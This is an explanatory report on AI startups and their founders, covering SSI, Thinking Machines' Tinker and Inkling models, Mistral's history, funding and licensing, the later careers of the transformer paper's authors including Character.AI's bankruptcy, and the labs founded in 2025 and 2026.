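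The second shift came in July 2026 with the Nvidia partnership. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, explaining that "our research is worth scaling". Levy, Sutskever's co-founder, wrote that deep learning happens when a small, very able team operates a big computer, and that the computer had just got bigger.

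Scaling up does not contradict the November argument, since Sutskever had always expected to need a large computer once he had an idea worth testing on one. But outsiders have no way to judge the idea. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it had invested after gaining rare access to SSI's research and seeing significant milestones. Nvidia is therefore better informed than the public, but it also makes the chips that SSI will use. SSI has not disclosed how much compute it started with either, so a "tenfold" increase could still leave it with much less than the frontier labs have.

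### The model rumoured for August

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had been given access to a new model whose release would be the most important of the year. He did not name its developer. According to 机器之心, the AI commentator Andrew Curran then shared a rumour, which he described as unverified, that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

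Continual learning would be a major advance. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can refer to a document a user gives it during that conversation but doesn't remember it afterward. A model with continual learning would update its parameters as it read, and so remember the text. In earlier attempts, models often lost old knowledge or safety training as they learned something new. Globes reported speculation that SSI had solved this problem. It also quoted a post by a senior AI researcher at the University of Toronto, who had tried an unnamed company's model and found that it seemed to know everything the researcher had written in the last 15 years.

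All of this was rumour. The only specific claim about SSI's schedule came from an investor, and nobody publicly showed that Casado's model was SSI's. SSI released no model in August and still had not released one by mid-November. The rumours fit Sutskever's description of a system that learns on the job, which may be why people found them convincing. If SSI builds such a system, it will face a new safety problem, because tests before release cannot fully cover a model that keeps changing afterwards.

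### Thinking Machines and the case for customisation

Murati took nearly the opposite approach. When she announced Thinking Machines in February 2025, the company argued that knowledge of how to train advanced AI was concentrated in a few labs, and that these systems were hard for people to adapt to their own needs and values. It wanted to build AI that people could customise and work alongside, rather than focus only on systems that work alone. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the announcement of its first model, describes the company's mission as building AI "that extends human will and judgment".

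Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular task. Fine-tuning normally requires many expensive chips and engineers who know how to run them. With Tinker, Thinking Machines runs the hardware, while the customer chooses the data and training method and writes a short program on an ordinary computer. The program sends a batch of examples to Tinker through a programming interface, and Tinker calculates how to adjust the model to make the desired answers more likely. The program then sends a command to apply the adjustment, and can request sample answers to check whether the model has improved.

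Tinker keeps this affordable with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's parameters are arranged in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Many customers can therefore share one copy of a large model, each with a small add-on.

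In May 2026, Thinking Machines previewed what it calls interaction models, designed for live collaboration with a person. 凤凰网科技 describes them as central to Murati's vision of how AI should develop. They serve the company's aim of collaboration, while its main releases since then have focused on customisation.

### Inkling and its successors

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-3, but uses only 41 billion of them at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, of which only a few process each piece of text, so running it takes much less computation than its full size suggests. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens, or small pieces of data, from text, images, audio and video.

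In its announcement, Thinking Machines says Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommends it as a good starting point for customisation. On Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them, Inkling scored 1257, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1333. If these scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Sonnet 5's application about 61% of the time. Inkling was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1260, and a little behind the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2, at 1275. The result is respectable, but it covers only web design, and Thinking Machines chose which tests to feature.

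To demonstrate customisation, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training examples and a test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new version of itself. The task is trivial, but it shows why fine-tuning is useful, because instructions alone do not reliably achieve it.

Three more models have followed:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters in use at a time |
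|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | about 26 billion | 3 billion |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the second model performs about as well as Inkling at roughly a quarter of the size. It came two weeks after Inkling, which suggests either that the company was improving its methods quickly or that the first model had a lot of room for improvement.

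Inkling 2 Small is the more important step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares it with four other models on six tests of coding and AI research, and it comes second on four and third on two. On a separate set of 69 problems in making programs run faster on AI chips, it solved an average of 54, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Opus 5.5. By the company's own figures, Thinking Machines is competitive among open-weight developers but still behind the frontier.

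The newest release, Inkling 2 Mini, is small enough to run on a customer's own equipment. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) explains that the model passes data through some of its layers three times so that it performs like a larger model without needing as much memory.

Murati is betting, according to Axios, that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can customise. This is plausible for companies with specialised data, secrets to protect or a very large number of routine tasks. But frontier models may improve so fast that next year's general model beats this year's customised one. Customers who want to fine-tune an open-weight model can also choose from several strong Chinese ones.

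### Different answers to the same crisis

Sutskever and Murati both worked closely with Sam Altman and distrusted him for overlapping reasons, but their companies imply different views of what is wrong with AI development. SSI avoids having customers because it sees commercial pressure as the problem, while Thinking Machines gives customers the means to change how AI behaves because it thinks too few people control that.

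Each approach looks risky to people who favor the other. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A secretive company that built the first superintelligence would hold far more power than any lab does today, and the public would have to trust the company's claim that the system was safe. Outsiders can currently test Thinking Machines' models and find their faults, but they cannot check whether safety is ahead of capabilities at SSI, which has released neither a model nor any notable research.

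Both founders have moved towards a middle position on releasing AI. Sutskever now favours gradual release. Murati's Thinking Machines initially offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker, where it kept control of the model. It planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside testers had looked for dangerous behaviour.

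## Why was Mistral founded by researchers from DeepMind and Meta?

Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to build a European company that would release its models openly. Unlike Anthropic's founders and Sutskever, who left OpenAI after long fights with its leaders, they had no such quarrel with their employers. They also knew how to train a good language model cheaply, which few people outside the big labs knew in early 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral was founded in Paris in April 2023.

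### How to train a good model cheaply

Mensch joined DeepMind's Paris office in 2020, after a doctorate on machine learning for brain imaging. He was a lead author on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known as the Chinchilla paper, which examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text.

The scaling laws that Anthropic's founders had helped to discover favoured larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Mensch and his colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. They also fitted a formula for a model's loss:

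L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it trains on more text.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the formula, 0.05 of its loss comes from limited size and 0.25 from limited text, so Gopher was much too large for the text it had. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about the same compute. Its loss from limited size is 0.08, and its loss from limited text is 0.16. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests and needed about a quarter of the compute to run.

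Lample and Lacroix worked at Meta's AI laboratory in Paris. Lample was known for teaching models to translate without examples of translated text, and the two had worked together on a system that proves theorems. They and 12 others wrote the paper on LLaMA, the family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023.

Chinchilla's rule gives the best model for a given training budget, but a company with many users also pays each time the model answers, and a smaller model costs less to run. The LLaMA team therefore trained small models on far more text than the rule recommends. The smallest had 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, about 140 per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than 13 times larger.

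Training the smallest LLaMA took about 82,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $165,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, took about a million chip-hours, or $2 million. Salaries, data preparation and failed experiments add a lot to these figures, but a startup could afford the total. The LLaMA team had also used only publicly available text. Lample and Lacroix had just done almost exactly the work that Mistral needed to do first.

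Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, five months after the company was founded. In Mistral's own tests, it beat a version of Meta's Llama 2 that was nearly twice its size. In December, Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on most of the tests Mistral reported.

### Openness, efficiency and Europe

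In interviews, Mensch has said that the leading labs published most of what they learned until about 2022, and that he did not want to work under the secrecy that followed. DeepMind, for instance, described Chinchilla in detail but never released the model.

This explains less about Lample and Lacroix, because Meta was the most open of the large labs. It gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. It prohibited commercial use, but lifted most of that restriction with Llama 2 in July 2023, soon after the two had left. Conditions inside Meta may have mattered more. The Information reported in 2023 that the LLaMA researchers had been competing for computing power with another Meta team building its own language model.

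Mistral boasted of its efficiency, but it also needed to be efficient because it could not outspend its rivals. Mensch told The Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that he wanted Mistral to be the most capital-efficient company in AI, and that its newest model had cost less than €20 million to train.

The founders made the case for a European AI company in a memo to early investors, which the news site Sifted published in June 2023. They argued that a few American companies were coming to dominate generative AI, and that businesses would not want to send sensitive data to models they could not inspect. Mensch later added a cultural argument, telling The New York Times that AI models shape how people understand the world and that French and American values differ. Cédric O, one of Mistral's founding advisers, was France's digital minister until 2022.

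This argument was also good business. The founders' patriotism may well have been sincere, but it required no sacrifice from them. European governments and banks wanted a local supplier, and hardly any existed. The founders were French researchers who already lived in Paris, and they could own a large part of the company that filled the gap.

None of Mistral's three founders has cited a disagreement about safety. Mensch has dismissed talk of AGI as quasi-religious. According to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026), he still played down apocalyptic risks from AI in October 2026. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he has worried more about American control of AI than about catastrophe.

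### The rest of the LLaMA team

Business Insider found in May 2025 that only three of LLaMA's 14 authors still worked at Meta: Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar. The largest group had gone to Mistral, where Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril and Baptiste Rozière joined Lample and Lacroix.

The other six had gone to different employers: Eric Hambro to Anthropic, Aurélien Rodriguez to Cohere, Armand Joulin to Google DeepMind, Gautier Izacard to Microsoft, Naman Goyal to Thinking Machines, and Edouard Grave to Kyutai, a nonprofit research lab in Paris. Within little more than two years of publishing the method, Meta had lost most of the people who developed it, nearly all of them to competitors.

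### From a €105 million seed round to €21 billion

Mistral raised its seed round when it was about four weeks old and had no model. News reports put its valuation at €240 million.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | about €240 million | Lightspeed (US) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | about €1.9 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
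| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | €5.8 billion | General Catalyst (US) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |

ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in the 2025 round for about 11% of the company. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that manufacturers led the last two rounds and that the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the 2026 one. The European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

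Mistral's business has changed along with its investors. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, a 2026 article on the French site Developpez.com, describes a company that began as a direct rival to OpenAI, fell behind because it lacked computing power and money, and then grew by selling digital sovereignty. Mistral uses that term to mean that customers control their data, their models and the machines that run them. It adapts models to a customer's data, installs them on the customer's own computers if asked, and rents out computing power. Mistral says in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it works with more than 125 large businesses, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML. ASML is also a major shareholder, so its investment isn't a purely financial judgment of Mistral.

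In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Mistral's revenue was running at more than $400 million a year, about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Mensch expected the rate to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026.

Mistral is spending heavily on data centres. It borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to equip a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, and it aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027. According to Nolan, it trained its current flagship model on a 10-megawatt cluster, one-twentieth of that capacity.

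### Which models are open

That flagship is Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, but the company has not always released the weights of its best models.

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Free for any use |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
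| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Free for research; commercial users had to pay |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Free for any use |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Free, except for companies that sell access to models |

Less than a year after its founding, Mistral was keeping its most capable model closed and giving away smaller ones. In *Mistral Large 2*, Willison judged Large 2's terms less open than those of Meta's Llama 3.1, released a day earlier. Mistral did not return to fully permissive terms for its largest model until Large 3.

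According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model's licence lets a business run it internally or build it into a product without asking. The licence makes a significant exception for companies whose customers reach the model directly and largely control what goes into it. These companies need a separate licence from Mistral, however small they are. Moonshot requires a similar agreement for Kimi K3 only above $20 million in revenue.

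This weakens Mistral's promise that customers are never tied to a single supplier. The full model needs eight of Nvidia's top chips. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four, but most businesses would still want someone else to host it. A European hosting company can do so only if Mistral agrees.

Mistral's open-weight models are also not fully open source, because nobody outside the company can check what text they were trained on or repeat the training. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on criteria like these, called Large 3 "lightweight on openness" in December 2025, even though its licence was more permissive than Large 4's. Mistral is much more open than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has treated openness as a commercial choice and changed how open its models are when the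 business required it.

### How independent Mistral is

Doubts about Mistral's independence began in February 2024, when it announced that Microsoft would sell its models through the Azure cloud service and invest €15 million. Mistral launched its first closed flagship model the same day. Some members of the European Parliament were angry, because Mistral had recently lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act by presenting itself as Europe's alternative to the American tech giants. But the investment was less than 1% of Mistral's value, and the deal was not exclusive. Microsoft still sells Mistral's models, but there is no sign that it controls the company.

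American investors matter more. They led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Salesforce's venture arm and funds managed by BlackRock took part in the latest one. But Mistral no longer depends on them for new money, since European and Korean investors led the last two rounds.

Mistral depends most on Nvidia, and no European company makes chips comparable to Nvidia's. Mistral emphasises that it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, but it used 3,800 Nvidia chips, and its expansion plans require many thousands more.

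A US export-control order in June 2026 showed why independence matters to customers. It forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models for nearly three weeks, Nolan reports. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, argues that nobody can cut off a model whose weights are public. That is true for customers who have already downloaded the weights and own the chips to run them. But the US government could also restrict chip sales to Europe, and Mistral would then struggle to train better models.

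### Well behind the leaders

Mistral was once close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* ranks the model fourth among the 68 that Epoch was tracking at the time of its release. On Epoch's combined measure of capability, Large 2 scores 126, compared with 128 for a leading OpenAI model of that spring and 130 for Anthropic's.

The gap is now much wider. The testing company Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Cornelißen reports these scores for 29 October 2026:

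| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open | 26 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Large 4 is still the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

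Large 4 does better at coding, where Mistral calls it the best open-weight model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks by typing commands, it scored 41%, one point above GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Large 4's lead among open models looked likely to be brief, because Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%, within a week.

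Mistral's most striking result is in computer security. The preview of Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. But *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) points out that several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused to attempt the task. The result is useful to a security team that needs a model that will do this work, but it is poor evidence that Large 4 is more skilled.

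The founders' early advantage in efficiency has also shrunk. Large 4 costs an average of $2.06 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, less than GLM-5.3 at $5.01 but more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs $0.60 and scores higher.

Mensch said in October 2026 that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months. Large 4 gained 13 percentage points on Terminal-Bench in three weeks of further training, but its rivals are improving too, and most of Mistral's planned computing capacity will not exist until 2027. In 2023 a small team could compete because it knew how to get more from a few million dollars of compute. Other labs have since learned the same methods, and many have far more chips.

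## What became of the eight authors of the 2017 transformer paper?

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. All eight of its authors have since left Google. Seven founded companies and one joined OpenAI. Google's caution is a fair explanation of why Noam Shazeer left in 2021, but most of the others fit poorly into the popular story that Google invented a technology and then lost it through caution. OpenAI was also already building on the transformer while most of the eight still worked at Google.

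### What the paper introduced

The transformer is a neural network for sequences such as sentences. Earlier recurrent networks read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so they could not process the hundredth word until they had processed the first 99. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with a mechanism called attention. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with every word's key, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. The formula is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights. In "The gate squeaked because it was rusty", a trained network can give "gate" a large weight when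 it processes "it". Chips can make all these comparisons at once, which made it practical to train very large models on very large amounts of text. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

In English-to-French translation, the authors' larger model scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, while the best earlier system scored 41.3 and needed about 50 times as much compute. The authors listed their names in random order and described each person's part in a footnote. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first transformers, and Shazeer devised the version of attention in the formula above. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested variants of the model, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan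 Gomez rebuilt the software that trained it.

### Where each author went

| Author | Left Google | Founded or joined | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | NEAR | NEAR (2026) |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Cohere | Chief executive of Cohere (2026) |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI | Nvidia (2026) |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI | Anthropic (2025) |
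| Noam Shazeer | 2021, and again in 2026 | Character.AI | OpenAI (2026) |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive | Chief executive of Inceptive (2024) |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI | OpenAI (2025) |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI | Chief technology officer of Sakana AI (2025) |

Polosukhin left first, before the paper appeared, and Jones left last, according to Neuron Makers' *Part V · The Transformer*. Polosukhin co-founded NEAR to develop software that could write programs, and the company hired students in several countries to produce training examples. Paying them across borders was so awkward that the founders turned to cryptocurrency and ended up building a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. NEAR has since returned to AI but is still best known for its blockchain.

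Gomez was a 20-year-old intern when he worked on the paper. In 2019 he paused a doctorate at Oxford to found Cohere in Toronto with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst. They wanted to supply language models to businesses that could not train their own. Cohere first competed with OpenAI on large general-purpose models, then focused on models that a bank or government department could run privately. Command A, released in March 2025, runs on only two Nvidia data-centre chips. Investors valued the company at $6.8 billion that August.

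Uszkoreit moved into biology. In 2021 he co-founded Inceptive, which uses AI to design molecules of RNA, the material in the main Covid-19 vaccines. He has said that those vaccines and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, persuaded him to switch.

Kaiser is the only one of the eight who did not start a company. He had written papers with Ilya Sutskever at Google, and he joined him at OpenAI in 2021. He later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

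Jones told CNBC in 2023 that Google's bureaucracy had grown until he felt he could not get anything done. He founded Sakana AI in Tokyo that year with David Ha, another former Google researcher, and Ren Ito, a former diplomat. In its early work, Sakana combined existing open models instead of training a giant one. Its software produced many combinations, tested them, and made new ones from the best. Jones has since said that he is tired of transformers and that researchers neglect the alternatives. Gomez made a similar point in March 2024, when seven of the eight (Parmar could not attend) met on stage at an Nvidia conference. VentureBeat reported that it was their first appearance as a group.

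### Adept and Essential AI

Vaswani and Parmar founded Adept in early 2022 with David Luan, who had run engineering at OpenAI and then worked on large models at Google. Parmar has said that Google moved slowly because it put its existing products first, and that she wanted to build new ones. Adept planned to build an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software. Its first demonstration, ACT-1, took a typed request for a family house within a budget and searched a property website for one by clicking and typing.

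Investors put $65 million into Adept in April 2022 and another $350 million in March 2023, when they valued it at at least $1 billion. Vaswani and Parmar had left by the second round. They started Essential AI in December 2022. Little is public about why they split from Luan.

Adept kept training its own general models. In January 2024 it called one of them, Fuyu-Heavy, the third most capable model for both images and text, after OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra. But Adept had no widely used product to fund the next model, which would cost far more. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of his team and licensed the company's technology. Adept said that continuing to build both general models and its agent would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money.

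The New York Times later put Amazon's payment at about $330 million, and Semafor reported that Adept's investors would roughly get their money back. Dataconomy calls the deal an "acquihire", meaning one made mainly to obtain staff, and lists it with Microsoft's $650 million deal for key people at Inflection. A transformer author's name helped Adept raise its first money, but neither of the two transformer authors was still at the company when Amazon made its deal.

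Essential AI, a smaller company, raised $56.5 million in 2023 from investors that included Google, Nvidia and Nvidia's rival AMD. It first planned to automate office work, then turned to open models. In 2025 one of its founders expressed hope that it would become a Western version of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab known for strong and cheap open-weight models. Its main release, in December 2025, had only 8 billion parameters.

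By then Parmar had gone to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026 Nvidia hired Vaswani and the rest of the team to work on Nemotron, its family of open models. Goldman writes in *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* that Essential AI had relied on AMD's chips, and that Nvidia acted partly to take the team away from AMD.

### Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. By 2020 he was working on chatbots with Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who had led the development of one called Meena. In tests that Google published that January, people judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Averaged across the two criteria, 79% of Meena's replies passed, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best rival chatbots.

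Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to release their chatbot to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google's executives refused several times because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said that big companies worried too much about their brands to launch anything fun.

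Character.AI trained its own models. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, it opened a website where people could invent a character and talk to it. It raised $150 million in March 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. It soon had millions of users, many of them teenagers, but few paid, and the models were expensive to train and run.

In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders and about 30 of their colleagues. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) gives the deal's reported cost to Google as $2.7 billion. Much of the money went to Character.AI's shareholders, including Shazeer. Character.AI then stopped trying to build the largest models itself and relied more on other developers' open models.

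Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October, and other families later sued too. The companies settled several of these cases in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm. By then, Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

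Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 is an American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI named it in court papers. A judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The opening offer was $10 million.

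Forty-two state attorneys general objected because the buyer would also get users' private conversations. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, says the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards.

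Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International (2026). Disney, which told Character.AI in 2025 to stop using its characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. A court hearing on 7 and 8 December was to decide whether the sales could go ahead (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

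The two bids together come to about 2% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024. The comparison is rough because the lawsuits had since damaged the company, but it suggests that Google had paid mostly for the people. Google kept Shazeer, the most important of them, for less than two years. In June 2026, when he was co-leading Google's Gemini models, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he heads research on model architecture. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply, "Only took 10 years," in which he said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began.

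### Did Google lose the technology through caution?

Meena is the best evidence for this story. Google had a working chatbot, refused to release it, and lost the two people who most wanted it released. Google didn't open a chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. Parmar and Jones also complained that Google was slow, but they blamed a large company's priorities and bureaucracy more than fear of a dangerous product.

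Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) extends the explanation to Shazeer's second departure. It reports that new conversational products at Google still needed months of review by several departments, and that Google had deleted some of his contentious internal posts. The explanation is Huxiu's interpretation, as Shazeer's own announcement praised his colleagues and gave no reason for leaving.

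Other labs could use the transformer before most of its authors left Google. OpenAI needed only the published paper to build its first GPT model on the transformer in 2018, and it released GPT-3 in 2020, when six of the eight authors still worked at Google. Google could have kept the transformer to itself only by keeping it secret, which would have been unusual in 2017. AI researchers expected to publish, and a lab that stopped them would have struggled to hire good ones. The transformer itself built on a form of attention that university researchers published in 2014.

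Google also used the transformer in its search engine, where BERT, a transformer it released in 2018, was helping to interpret one in ten English-language searches in the United States by late 2019. But it delayed releasing a chatbot to the public. It had some reason to, because people rely on its search engine for facts, and early chatbots often invented them. The lawsuits against Character.AI concerned a different danger, but they make Google's stated safety concerns harder to dismiss as an excuse. Still, Google might have released a chatbot with better protection for children than Character.AI's, and learned from it earlier.

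Despite the delay, Google's Gemini models were among the best available in October 2026. Dey and Cai note that Shazeer has received credit for helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT, so Google's recovery depended partly on paying to bring back a researcher who had left.

The recovery has not been smooth. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported in July that the competition for researchers had hurt Google more than any other company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Several employees said they had resigned over an April agreement allowing the US military to use Google's technology, a complaint that the company was not cautious enough. When Google changed its AI leadership in August, Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

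Opportunities elsewhere explain the departures at least as much as Google's caution about releasing products. Five of the eight left in 2021, the year after GPT-3 showed how capable transformers could be, when investors would readily back anyone who had helped invent them. Polosukhin and Uszkoreit left to work on things that Google had not blocked, and Gomez had barely begun his career. Shazeer is the only one for whom there is good evidence that he left because Google refused to release a product.

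### How many reached the frontier

Seven of the eight authors founded companies, seven in total. Four of them tried to build frontier models: Vaswani and Parmar at Adept, Shazeer at Character.AI, and Gomez in Cohere's early years. Including Essential AI's ambitions doesn't change the count, because Vaswani and Parmar founded that company too. Sakana AI is harder to classify, but it began by looking for alternatives to ever-larger models.

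None of the seven companies is a frontier lab in December 2026. Of those that set out to build large language models, only Cohere is still run by its founders. Three of the authors ended up as employees of frontier labs that other people had founded, Shazeer and Kaiser at OpenAI and Parmar at Anthropic.

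## Who left to found labs in 2025 and 2026, and what do they want to do differently?

Most of the prominent researchers who founded labs in 2025 and 2026 left to pursue a technical idea they thought the large labs were neglecting or keeping to themselves. The large labs mostly train a language model to predict human writing and then refine it with further training. David Silver wants to build an AI that learns without human writing. Yann LeCun wants one that predicts what will happen in the world instead of which word comes next. Others accept language models but want to use them to automate research, either on AI itself or in fields such as materials science and medicine. So far, the best evidence for most of these ideas comes from work the founders did before they left.

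### Learning from experience

Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees and led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He left in January 2026, after a sabbatical, to run Ineffable Intelligence. An acquaintance told Kahn that Silver wanted to get back to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI" (*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026).

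Silver had made his technical case nine months earlier in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with Richard Sutton, one of the creators of reinforcement learning. The paper argues that human data limits language models because good text is running out and no text contains discoveries that nobody has made yet. Human feedback limits them too, because a model cannot learn a good strategy that its human raters think is bad. Kahn gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which expert commentators thought was a mistake but which turned out to be a key to winning.

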